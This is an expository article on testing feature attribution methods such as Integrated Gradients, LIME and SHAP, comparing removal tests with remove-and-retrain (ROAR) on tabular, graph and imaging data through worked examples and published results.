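# Testing feature attribution methods by retraining on tabular, graph and neuroimaging data

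## Feature attribution methods and the problem of testing them

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine learning model. The model takes in measurements, called features, such as a patient's test results, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of disease. An attribution method, or explainer, scores how much each feature contributed to that prediction. In *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for these methods, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) list medicine, finance, law and science among the fields that use them.

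There are dozens of such methods, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Anyone who uses these scores therefore needs a test to help them choose a method.

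Feature attribution methods are hard to test because nobody has the correct scores to compare with. A common test is to remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much worse the model does. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) also trains a new model on what remains. Researchers developed much of this approach on photographs, and it works less well for tables of patient or loan records, graphs such as molecules, and brain scans.

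### From a row of a table to a list of scores

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model on health survey records of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. Each row of the data describes one person, and the model uses four columns: age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. An attribution method takes the model and one row, and returns four signed numbers, one per column.

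The model is linear, so it multiplies each column by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A natural way to score a column is to multiply its coefficient by the difference between this person's value and the average value. Someone of exactly average age then scores zero for age, even if age has the largest coefficient in the model. The score describes one prediction, so a column can matter a great deal to the model overall and still contribute nothing to the score for a particular row.

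Nonlinear models have no such obvious answer. For example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ outputs 3 for the row (1, 1, 1). The first column contributes 2. The remaining 1 comes from x₂ and x₃ jointly, since their product is 0 if either is 0, and attribution methods differ in how they divide it.

The plain gradient is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as one column changes slightly. The derivatives here are 2, x₃ and x₂, and every value in this row is 1, so the scores are (2, 1, 1). Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the column's own value, which leaves the scores for this row unchanged. At (1, 3, 1), however, the gradient is (2, 1, 3) and the product is (2, 3, 3), which adds up to 8 although the output is 5.

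Both methods use only the model's behaviour in the immediate neighbourhood of the row, so their scores can be badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the feature scores zero, even though it is the only reason the output is 1.

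Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual row, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered in that column:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of zero, the path for the example runs through the points (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2 along the whole path. The derivatives with respect to x₂ and x₃ are both α, which averages ½. The scores are therefore (2, 0.5, 0.5). The plain gradient's scores add up to 4, but these add up to 3, which equals f(x) − f(0). This property is called completeness, and it holds for Integrated Gradients in general.

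The choice of baseline can change the scores. The usual baseline for images is a black picture, but a table has several candidates, including a row of zeros, the column averages, or a row of the training data. Moving the baseline in the example from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) changes the scores to (2, 0, 1), which still add up to 3. Sarpong and Commey regard such answers as equally valid, each relative to its own baseline, which seems right. A column's Integrated Gradients score is therefore undefined without a stated baseline.

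LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), does not use derivatives. It makes many altered copies of the row, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients are the scores. Suppose the copies of (1, 1, 1) come from setting columns to zero in all eight combinations. If every copy counts equally, the fit gives (2, 0.5, 0.5), the same scores as Integrated Gradients. As the weighting concentrates on near copies, the last two scores rise towards 1, and LIME's scores approach those of the gradient. The user chooses the weighting.

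SHAP borrows from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the columns as players who join a game one after another, and score each column by its average marginal contribution over all possible orders of joining, its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of columns that leaves out column i, d is the number of columns, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the columns in S are known. In the example, with zero standing in for an unknown column, x₂ adds nothing if it becomes known before x₃ and adds 1 if it becomes known after. Each case covers half of the possible orders, so x₂ scores 0.5. The Shapley value agrees with Integrated Gradients on this function, but not on every function. For the function min(x₁, x₂), at the row (1, 3) with a zero baseline,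 Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective".

| Method | Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 1, 0) | 2, 0, 1 | 3 |
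| LIME, copies made with zeros | 2, 0.5 to 1, 0.5 to 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Shapley value, zero for unknown columns | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 |

In practice, all of these except the two gradient methods are approximations. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, uses 50 steps along the path for Integrated Gradients, 1,000 altered copies per row for LIME, and 200 training rows as the background from which SHAP fills in unknown columns.

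### Why there is no answer key

Anyone can read off what the toy function's output depends on, but nobody can do this for a large trained model, which is why attribution methods exist. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if people knew what was important to the model, they would not need to estimate it.

Two kinds of test partly avoid this problem. The first uses models whose important features are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions that used at most ten words of any product review, and found that LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. But people can already read such models. The second uses an invented dataset in which the labels depend on chosen columns. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, if the labels depend on columns A and B, but C and D happen to be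 correlated with A and B, a model can predict very well from C and D alone. An explainer that correctly identifies C and D will then fail the test, because the answer key is based on how the labels were generated rather than on which columns the model uses.

Researchers long judged image attributions by eye. An attribution for an image is a heatmap, and a heatmap that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird seems right. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), early testing was mostly qualitative, with a fair share of confirmation bias. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that visual inspection is a poor test. A simple edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produced pictures strikingly similar to some methods' heatmaps. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. The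 bird's outline remained in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input well after the network had lost what it had learned, although the signed ranking of the pixels lost its correlation with the original ranking almost at once. Their explanation is that both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map.

(Their randomisation test is itself open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its verdicts depend on the data: guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that failed the original test, passed on redesigned tasks.)

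A heatmap over an image can be visibly wrong, for example if it highlights an empty corner. Tables don't allow even this weak check, because their columns have no shape or position. The entries of a matrix of connection strengths between brain regions also have no shape or position that the eye can use, so a high score for the link between two regions looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

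A specialist can still compare the scores with her expectations, but this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They describe an imaginary explainer for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of bad predictions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. They worry more about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. They also argue that faithfulness is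 a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

### Faithful to the model, or informative about the world

Even an attribution method that is perfectly faithful to the model may be the wrong tool for finding which genes drive a disease, because a model can predict the disease well while ignoring a gene that drives it and using one that doesn't.

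Chen and colleagues trace the difference to a choice inside SHAP. To compute v(S), the analyst has to decide how to fill in the unknown columns. Interventional SHAP fills them with values from the data regardless of the known columns, while observational SHAP uses values that are likely given the known columns. In the mortality example, they left body mass index out of the model. The interventional version gave it a score of zero, but the observational version gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with columns the model uses.

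Spreading credit to features the model doesn't use is an error when the aim is to explain the model, but it helps when the aim is to learn about biology. One experiment used real gene expression data from leukaemia patients, a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the others. The observational version, which gives credit to the dropped genes too, recovered more of the 40 true genes.

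A model can also rely on features that have no relation to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) studies such features, called suppressor variables, which still improve the prediction. In the simplest case, x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, so it relies heavily on x₂, and a faithful method must give x₂ a large score. A scientist who reads that score as a sign that x₂ is linked to the disease will be wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes several popular methods for systematically giving importance to suppressor variables. It would be fairer to criticize the use of these scores to find features related to the label. A test of attribution methods has to check either whether the scores identify the features the model relies on or whether they identify the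 features related to the label, and much of the argument over retraining is about which.

### Removing features from the trained model

Removal tests try to measure faithfulness without an answer key. If the top-ranked features really are the ones the model relies on, then taking them away should change the output most. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave the idea its standard form for images. They ranked small square regions by attribution score, replaced them one at a time with random pixel values, most relevant first, and recorded the model's output f after each step. The method's mark is the average fall over all L steps, counting the untouched image as step zero:

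AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], averaged over all images

In the toy function, with zero as the fill value (the value put in place of a removed feature), removing x₁, then x₂, then x₃ takes the output from 3 to 1, 0 and 0. The falls from the original output, starting before any removal, are 0, 2, 3 and 3, so the mark, their average, is 2. The order x₂, x₃, x₁ gets 1.25. A random order, the control that any useful method should beat, averages about 1.67. One limit is that the test uses only the ordering, so the gradient's (2, 1, 1) and Integrated Gradients' (2, 0.5, 0.5) get the same mark. Another is that no list of separate scores can predict every removal correctly, because the output falls by 1 whether x₂, x₃ or both are removed.

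Tests that add or remove features and measure the change in the model's output have many variants. Deletion curves plot the output as features are removed, and insertion curves plot it as the top features are added back to an empty input. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still treats this pair as the common test for images. For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses two related scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, and lower is better. For tables, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score from −1 to 1 for how well the attributions agree with the changes in prediction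 when features are perturbed.

Chen and colleagues ran a removal test on tabular loan data. For each applicant, they set up to ten of the top-ranked columns to their averages, one by one, and tracked the predicted odds of default. The odds fell far faster under the interventional ranking than under the observational one, as one would expect because the test only queries the model.

### The objection from distribution shift

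There is no guarantee of how a model will behave on data unlike its training data, and removing features creates such data. A photograph with grey holes in it resembles nothing in the training set. In a table, no living patient has a blood pressure of zero, and even replacing a value with the column average can produce an impossible one. If a yes/no column is coded 1 and 0 and 30% of the entries are yes, its average is 0.3. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to the test of Samek and colleagues. They wrote that the score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything the network was trained on. They thought this was less of a concern for linear and logistic models, so the objection is weaker for the loan example, but it still applies to neural networks trained on tables.

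Hooker and colleagues took a network with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value. The network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the pictures, so lost information can account for only a small part of the original network's drop in accuracy.

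Hase and colleagues question the usual claim that removal tests without retraining are simply confounded. They argue that when a particular trained model's confidence drops, the cause is clear, because replacing the features changed the output. A model that had seen such inputs in training might have reacted differently, but it would be a different model. This is a good point, and it weakens the claim of confounding.

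Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that removing a feature can give the model an input unlike any it was trained on. For example, a test might take a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words and remove each word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. The test then compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask symbol, which never appeared in training. The output for the mask symbol depends on things like the random starting weights, so people misread the result if they take it as a measure of what the model learned from data.

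The choice of fill value also affects the results. *Back to the Baseline* cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods on insertion and deletion tests changed with the fill value. For this reason, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds of perturbation in its evaluation.

A natural way to make altered inputs familiar to a model is to train it on them. Hase and colleagues train the model they will explain on randomly masked copies of its inputs alongside the originals, which lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on average. This requires control over how that model is trained. Hooker and colleagues instead leave the explained model unchanged and train a new one on the altered data.

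## The case for retraining: how remove-and-retrain works

A trained model treats a fill value like any other number. If a test sets a patient's blood pressure to zero, the model processes the zero as a real measurement. Hooker and colleagues argue that a model treats a fill value as uninformative only if it has learned to do so from its training data. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) therefore needs a second model. Hooker and colleagues presented the test at a workshop in 2018 and published it in 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

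### The protocol

1. Train a model on the original data. This is the explained model.
2. Run the attribution method on every training example and every test example, and rank each example's features by score.
3. Choose a fraction t. In every example, replace the top-ranked fraction t of the features with a fill value. Hooker and colleagues used the average value of each colour channel, and set t to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
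4. Train a new model of the same design on the altered training set, from random starting weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. Do this several times (they did it five times) and take the average, because accuracy varies a little from one training run to the next.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each t, and plot accuracy against t.
6. Do the same with a random ranking of the features, and compare the two curves.

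A better attribution method makes accuracy fall more steeply. A method beats the random control at a given t if the model retrained using the method's ranking is less accurate than the one retrained using the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues added another control, a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how sharply the brightness changes around them and so depends only on the image, not on the model.

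Keep and retrain changes step 3 to keep the top-ranked fraction t and fill in everything else, so a good ranking preserves accuracy. For a random ranking, keeping 10% of the pixels is the same as removing 90%, and the two accuracies on ImageNet nearly match, at 63.60% and 63.53%.

The procedure works on tables with little change. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) removes one more feature at each step, so a table with D columns produces D + 1 datasets, including the original, and each needs its own model. The area under the accuracy curve is then used as a single score. The four-column mortality data needs five small models, which take little compute to train. Computing the attributions can take more compute than the retraining. With 1,000 altered copies per row, LIME would need about 25.5 million model evaluations to cover all 25,535 people.

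ROAR uses a per-sample ranking, so it may remove age from one person's row and income ratio from another's. A researcher can instead average the scores over all rows to get a fixed ranking, then remove the same columns from every row.

### What the retrained model estimates

Retraining makes the training and test data match again, because both now contain the same kind of gaps. A more formal argument for retraining comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), who analysed 26 explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing* according to how each one removes features. They argue that the only way to remove features that is consistent with the axioms of probability is to average the model's output over the values the missing features could plausibly take, given the features that remain.

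Suppose that a model outputs the true probability of the label y given all the columns. Averaging it in this way over the missing columns, with only the set S known, gives

E[ P(y | X) | X_S = x_S ] = P(y | x_S)

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given the remaining columns. The output of a new model trained only on the columns in S approaches this probability, given enough data and a standard loss. Retraining therefore removes features properly without modelling how the columns depend on each other, but it takes a lot of compute.

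The equality holds only if both models are close to optimal. Its derivation also assumes that the same columns are removed from every example, whereas ROAR removes different features from each. The equality implies that retraining corresponds to the observational version of SHAP rather than the interventional one, so correlated columns can substitute for each other.

### A test with a known answer

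Hooker and colleagues checked their reasoning on invented data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. They generated each example x and its label y as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,  y = 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0

Here z, η and the 16 entries of ε are drawn from a standard normal distribution for each example. The vectors a and d stay the same for the whole dataset, and a is zero except in its first four entries. All 16 features contain the shared noise η, and the four informative ones also contain a small contribution from z.

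They fitted a linear model by least squares and compared the true ranking, a random ranking, and the inverted true ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the inverted ranking, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy under the inverted ranking held until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

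A version with three columns shows why. Let x₁ = 0.2z + η, x₂ = 0.1z + η and x₃ = η, leaving out ε. A model that computes x₁ − x₃ gets 0.2z, which always has the right sign. If x₃ is set to its average, zero, the same model outputs 0.2z + η, and the sign is right only about 56% of the time. A retrained model can compute x₁ − x₂ instead, which gives 0.1z and perfect accuracy again, because the other two columns contain all the information needed to predict the label.

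However, the original model did rely on x₃, a suppressor variable, so a faithful explainer has to give it a large score. The same is generally true of the 12 "uninformative" features in the full experiment, because the least-squares model uses them to cancel η. The experiment therefore shows that retraining identifies the features that carry information about the label. It is weaker evidence that retraining identifies the features the explained model uses, because the supposedly true ranking does not depend on that model.

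### The same argument for tables

Statisticians have made a similar case about tabular data in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019). (This is Giles Hooker; Sara Hooker is the lead author of the ROAR paper.) Hooker and Mentch study permutation importance, which shuffles one column across the rows and measures how much the model's error grows. This gives each column one score for the whole dataset, not one per prediction. Every shuffled value is real, but the combinations may be impossible. For example, if the columns include sex and pregnancy status, shuffling either one can produce rows describing pregnant men.

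They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten columns, so the correct order of importance was known. With independent columns, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all got the order right. When the first two columns had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above three other columns with the same weight, and often above a column with a larger one. The training data had almost no rows in which one of the pair was high and the other low, but shuffling produced many. For such rows, the forest's predictions are averages of distant training rows. Linear regression kept the right order, which would be expected if distribution shift matters less for linear models.

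One of their remedies drops the column and trains a new model without it. Another shuffles the column and then trains a new model on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of columns the same. Both avoid the impossible rows, but they also change what the score means. For a linear model with two linearly related columns, the score of one column after retraining is proportional to

β²(1 − ρ²)

where β is the column's coefficient and ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, the column gets 19% of the score of an independent column with the same coefficient and variance. This makes sense if importance means what a column adds to the others. It is a poor measure of how strongly the model responds to the column, and critics of retraining make much of such redundancy.

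Whether to retrain also matters on real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 columns. Temperature ranked as important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant under permutation with retraining. Nobody knows the correct order, so we can't tell from this example which ranking is better.

Researchers can also avoid impossible rows without retraining. In the simulation, Hooker and Mentch got the same order by drawing new values for a column that fitted the rest of the row and querying the original model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They object that shuffled tables contain retired children and people who finished school before they were born. One of their methods rescales every column to a normal distribution, predicts each column from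 the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts the result back to the original scale. The new rows then follow the same distribution as the real ones if the rescaled columns are jointly normal. Tables with many yes/no columns may not meet that condition. Where it holds, a researcher can avoid most of the distribution shift and still test the model she wants to explain.

Some work also applies the principle behind ROAR without training a second model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model's training covered such changes. If a test masks words, the explained model itself must have been trained on masked text, as in the experiments of Hase and colleagues.

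### The original results on photographs

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on ImageNet, Food 101 (pictures of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). An earlier removal test by Samek and colleagues altered at most 15.7% of each image and used 5,040 images per dataset. ROAR altered up to 90% of every image, including all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Hooker and colleagues used 18 rankings, three datasets and five fractions, and tested both keeping and removing the top-ranked pixels, which produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

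The basic methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Hooker and colleagues also tested versions that combine 15 attributions, each computed on a copy of the image with random noise added. SmoothGrad averages the 15, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. The study did not include LIME or SHAP, two popular methods for tabular data.

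The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet, where a network trained on intact images reached 76.68%. The SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rows use the plain gradient as the underlying method.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
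| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

Under ROAR, the three basic methods did worse than a random ranking, and plain SmoothGrad did no better than they did. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on all three datasets. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes a striking conflict between such results and the theory behind the attribution methods. One possible explanation is that ranking pixels by signed score puts strongly negative ones last, even though the network may rely on them heavily.

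Hooker and colleagues put little weight on keep and retrain because most methods scored within a fairly narrow range, and they concluded that it is an easier task. But in the table, the two tests put the seven rankings in exactly opposite orders. Integrated Gradients does worse than random under ROAR but better under keep and retrain, and its lead there is much larger on Birdsnap (62.64% against 37.24%) than on ImageNet. The reversal is not complete everywhere, since SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random in both tests on Food 101 and Birdsnap, and also on ImageNet once 30% of the pixels remain. Still, "no better than random" is a result about removal, and anyone who quotes it should also mention keep and retrain.

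The best method also varied, even among photograph datasets. On ImageNet and Food 101, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad worked best when applied to the plain gradient. On Birdsnap, they worked best when applied to Guided Backprop, where removing the top 90% of pixels left an accuracy of about 5%.

### What a drop in accuracy means

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the model being explained, though the two share a design. They defend the test by considering its possible outcomes. If accuracy drops more than it does under random removal, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model, which counts in favor of the attribution method that found them.

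If accuracy doesn't drop, there are two possible reasons. The removed features may have been useless to the model, perhaps because it couldn't use the information they carried, as with a curved relationship in a linear model. In that case the test works as intended. Alternatively, other features may contain the same information, and accuracy might not fall until all the copies are gone. Hooker and colleagues address this by measuring accuracy at several values of t, so that a late fall can reveal the redundancy. This helps if the ranking puts the copies close together, but not much if the model uses one copy and ignores the other, because a faithful explainer will then rank the ignored copy near the bottom.

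Hooker and colleagues concede that remove-and-retrain can misjudge a correct explainer when the model ignores some features. A decision stump, for example, is a tree with a single split, so it uses only one feature. Suppose that columns A and D are identical and the stump splits on A. A correct explainer ranks A first and gives D a score of zero. After A is removed, the retrained stump splits on D and is as accurate as before. If D comes last in the ranking, accuracy holds until almost every column has been removed. A random ranking will usually remove both columns sooner, so accuracy falls earlier and the random ranking appears better than the correct one. For such models, Hooker and colleagues recommend recomputing the attributions after each round of retraining. They consider the ordinary test valid for linear models and neural networks, where every feature can contribute to a prediction.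 This restriction matters more for tables than for photographs, because tree-based models are common on tabular data and a small tree may ignore most of the columns.

The NeurIPS committee accepted Hooker and colleagues' paper after discussing it "extensively and controversially", and asked them to clarify what was new. It pointed to recursive feature elimination, an older technique that trains a model, drops the least useful features and trains again. That technique chooses features for a model, whereas ROAR uses retraining to evaluate attribution methods.

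In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still describe ROAR and keep and retrain as "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria in the literature", because both methods explicitly control for distribution shift. They name the computation required as the main limitation. Their endorsement is fair with regard to distribution shift, but a test can avoid that problem and still measure something other than faithfulness. According to one of the NeurIPS reviewers, Hooker and colleagues had treated information as important if a classifier can use it to predict the label. By that definition, a feature can be important even if the explained model never used it.

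## The case against: retraining tests the data, not the model

The decision stump example shows that remove-and-retrain can penalise an explainer for correctly indicating that a model does not use a duplicate column. Critics see this as part of a wider problem, which is that the test measures how much information about the label remains in the data rather than which features the explained model used.

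Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, chose not to retrain for this reason. They were testing explainers for networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. In their view, a retrained network's accuracy indicates how informative the features could be, while the original network's accuracy on the same altered inputs shows how important the features are to that network. Not retraining also saved a great deal of computation. Hase and colleagues have a similar concern about EVAL-X, which trains a separate model just to evaluate explanations, because its results may not reflect faithfulness to the model that does the task.

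### What the score depends on

The objection is clearest with a fixed ranking, where the same columns are removed from every row. The retrained model's accuracy then depends on the data, the training procedure and the columns removed. The explained model affects the result only through the ranking.

Suppose a lender trains two networks of the same design on the same table. By chance, one comes to rely on yearly pay and the other on monthly pay. A ranking that is faithful to the first network is wrong about the second, but remove-and-retrain (ROAR) gives it the same score in both cases. Per-sample rankings give the explained model more influence, because its attribution scores determine which cells to blank in each row, and the pattern of blanks can leak information about the label. Even then, ROAR measures the accuracy of the retrained model rather than the explained one.

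*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* puts the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let N be all the features, S the ones the explainer ranks highest, and y the label. ROAR expects a good explainer to achieve

I(N∖S; y) ≈ 0

so that what remains after removal reveals almost nothing about the label. That requires the explainer to find every feature relevant to the task. But an explainer reports what the model learned, and nothing in standard learning theory guarantees that a model uses every relevant feature in proportion to its real usefulness. The model may have missed some of them through underfitting, or left some unused because others contained the same information.

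### A faithful ranking that loses

Suppose a table has three 0/1 columns and a label that is 1 in half of the rows. Columns x₁ and x₂ both equal the label in every row, and x₃ is an unrelated coin toss. The model outputs x₁ and ignores the other columns. A faithful explainer therefore ranks x₁ first and ties x₂ and x₃ at a score of zero.

After x₁ is removed, a retrained model uses x₂ and is still 100% accurate. The next removal depends on how the tie between x₂ and x₃ breaks. Accuracy stays at 100% if x₃ is removed, but falls to 50% if x₂ is removed, because only the coin toss x₃ is left. The average is 75%. If an explainer wrongly shares the credit between x₁ and x₂, both are removed first, and accuracy falls to 50%. ROAR counts a larger fall in accuracy as better, so it scores the wrong explainer higher.

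The table compares this with a removal test on the original model, with removed values replaced by the column average, 0.5. Without x₁, the original model performs at chance.

| Order of removal | Retrained, one removed | Retrained, two removed | Original, one removed | Original, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ and x₃ tied (faithful) | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| x₁ and x₂ tied, then x₃ | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
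| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Random | 100% | 83% | 83% | 67% |

With the original model, the first three orders get different scores after the first removal, and the faithful order does best. Scores from the retrained model don't distinguish an explainer that shares the credit from one that puts the unused column first. Keep and retrain doesn't help much here, because when only the top column is kept, the faithful order and the order that starts with x₂ both get 100%.

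*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article on Integrated Gradients, contains a two-feature version of this example. It describes a method that accurately reveals which feature the model uses, and raises the question of whether a poor ROAR result would make that method "lousy". Sara Hooker, lead author of the ROAR paper, was one of the article's reviewers.

The standard way of preparing tables creates exact copies. Most models need numbers, so analysts usually replace a category such as marital status with one yes/no column per possible value, which is called one-hot encoding. The columns for one category always add up to 1, so a retrained model can reconstruct any one of them from the others. If the category has only two values, each column is 1 minus the other, as with x₁ and x₂.

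In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) used the Adult Income census dataset, whose 14 columns become 100 after encoding. They summed the scores of all the encoded columns that came from the same categorical column and treated them as a single feature. Their removal tests did not retrain the model, but grouping columns this way would also eliminate the redundancy created by encoding in tests that do. The benchmark *AGOP-IxG* runs ROAR on a version of this dataset with 104 encoded features. If it ranks the encoded columns from one categorical column separately, its test will contain this redundancy.

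### A benchmark that left retraining out

Medical tables are also naturally redundant because many measurements track the same condition. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. Scott Lundberg, a co-creator of SHAP, and his colleagues compared it with other explainers on 21 metrics, with three ways of hiding features from a model. They ran the comparison on a table of kidney patients and two synthetic datasets. None of the metrics involved retraining, which they said "can produce misleading results in certain situations".

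Lundberg, Erion and colleagues were more specific in the version published in 2020, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, where they traced the trouble to cases in which "retrained models can swap dependence among correlated input features". In the three-column example, the retrained model swaps x₁ for x₂. Trees make such swaps easy because each split uses one column, and if two columns are almost the same, small differences in the training data can decide which one the tree picks. The kidney table has 333 features, so there are many opportunities for such swaps.

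The published benchmark has 15 metrics and hides a feature by replacing it with either its average or values drawn at random from the data. Both methods test the original model, but both can create rows unlike any real patient. Lundberg and colleagues accepted some distribution shift to keep testing the model they wanted to explain, which was reasonable for their purpose. However, they were evaluating their own explainer, which performed best, and they concede that metrics based on retraining are informative, so it would have been useful to see those results as well.

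Hameed and colleagues offer a way to limit the damage from distribution shift without training a replacement for the original model. They train a separate model on shuffled labels and use its performance as a floor. If the original model does worse than this on altered rows, they suspect the cause is how unusual the rows are, since losing information alone shouldn't push a model below the floor. They also add four columns of random numbers to the table. Once a removal test reaches the highest-ranked of these, they give little weight to further changes in performance, because the remaining features are probably unimportant. These checks show where a performance curve has become unreliable, but they can't correct it.

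### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues gave this dispute its usual name when they compared the two versions of SHAP and asked whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". The interventional version satisfies a rule called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. The observational version breaks this rule, as it did with body mass index in the mortality example.

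In the three-column example, the model's output for a row with label 1 is 0.5 above its average. Interventional SHAP gives all 0.5 to x₁. Observational SHAP gives 0.25 each to x₁ and x₂, since learning the value of either one reveals the output. Under ROAR, where lower accuracy after retraining is better, the observational scores beat the interventional ones, 50% to 75%, even though the model never uses x₂.

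Weaker correlations have the same effect to a lesser degree. One model that Chen and colleagues simulated is f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with columns that have mean zero and equal variance. For the row (1, 1, 1), both versions give the scores (1, 2, 3) if the columns are independent. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, the interventional scores stay the same, but the observational scores for x₂ and x₃ become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.9 these are 2.45 and 2.55, so the two columns look almost equally important even though the coefficient of x₃ is 1.5 times that of x₂.

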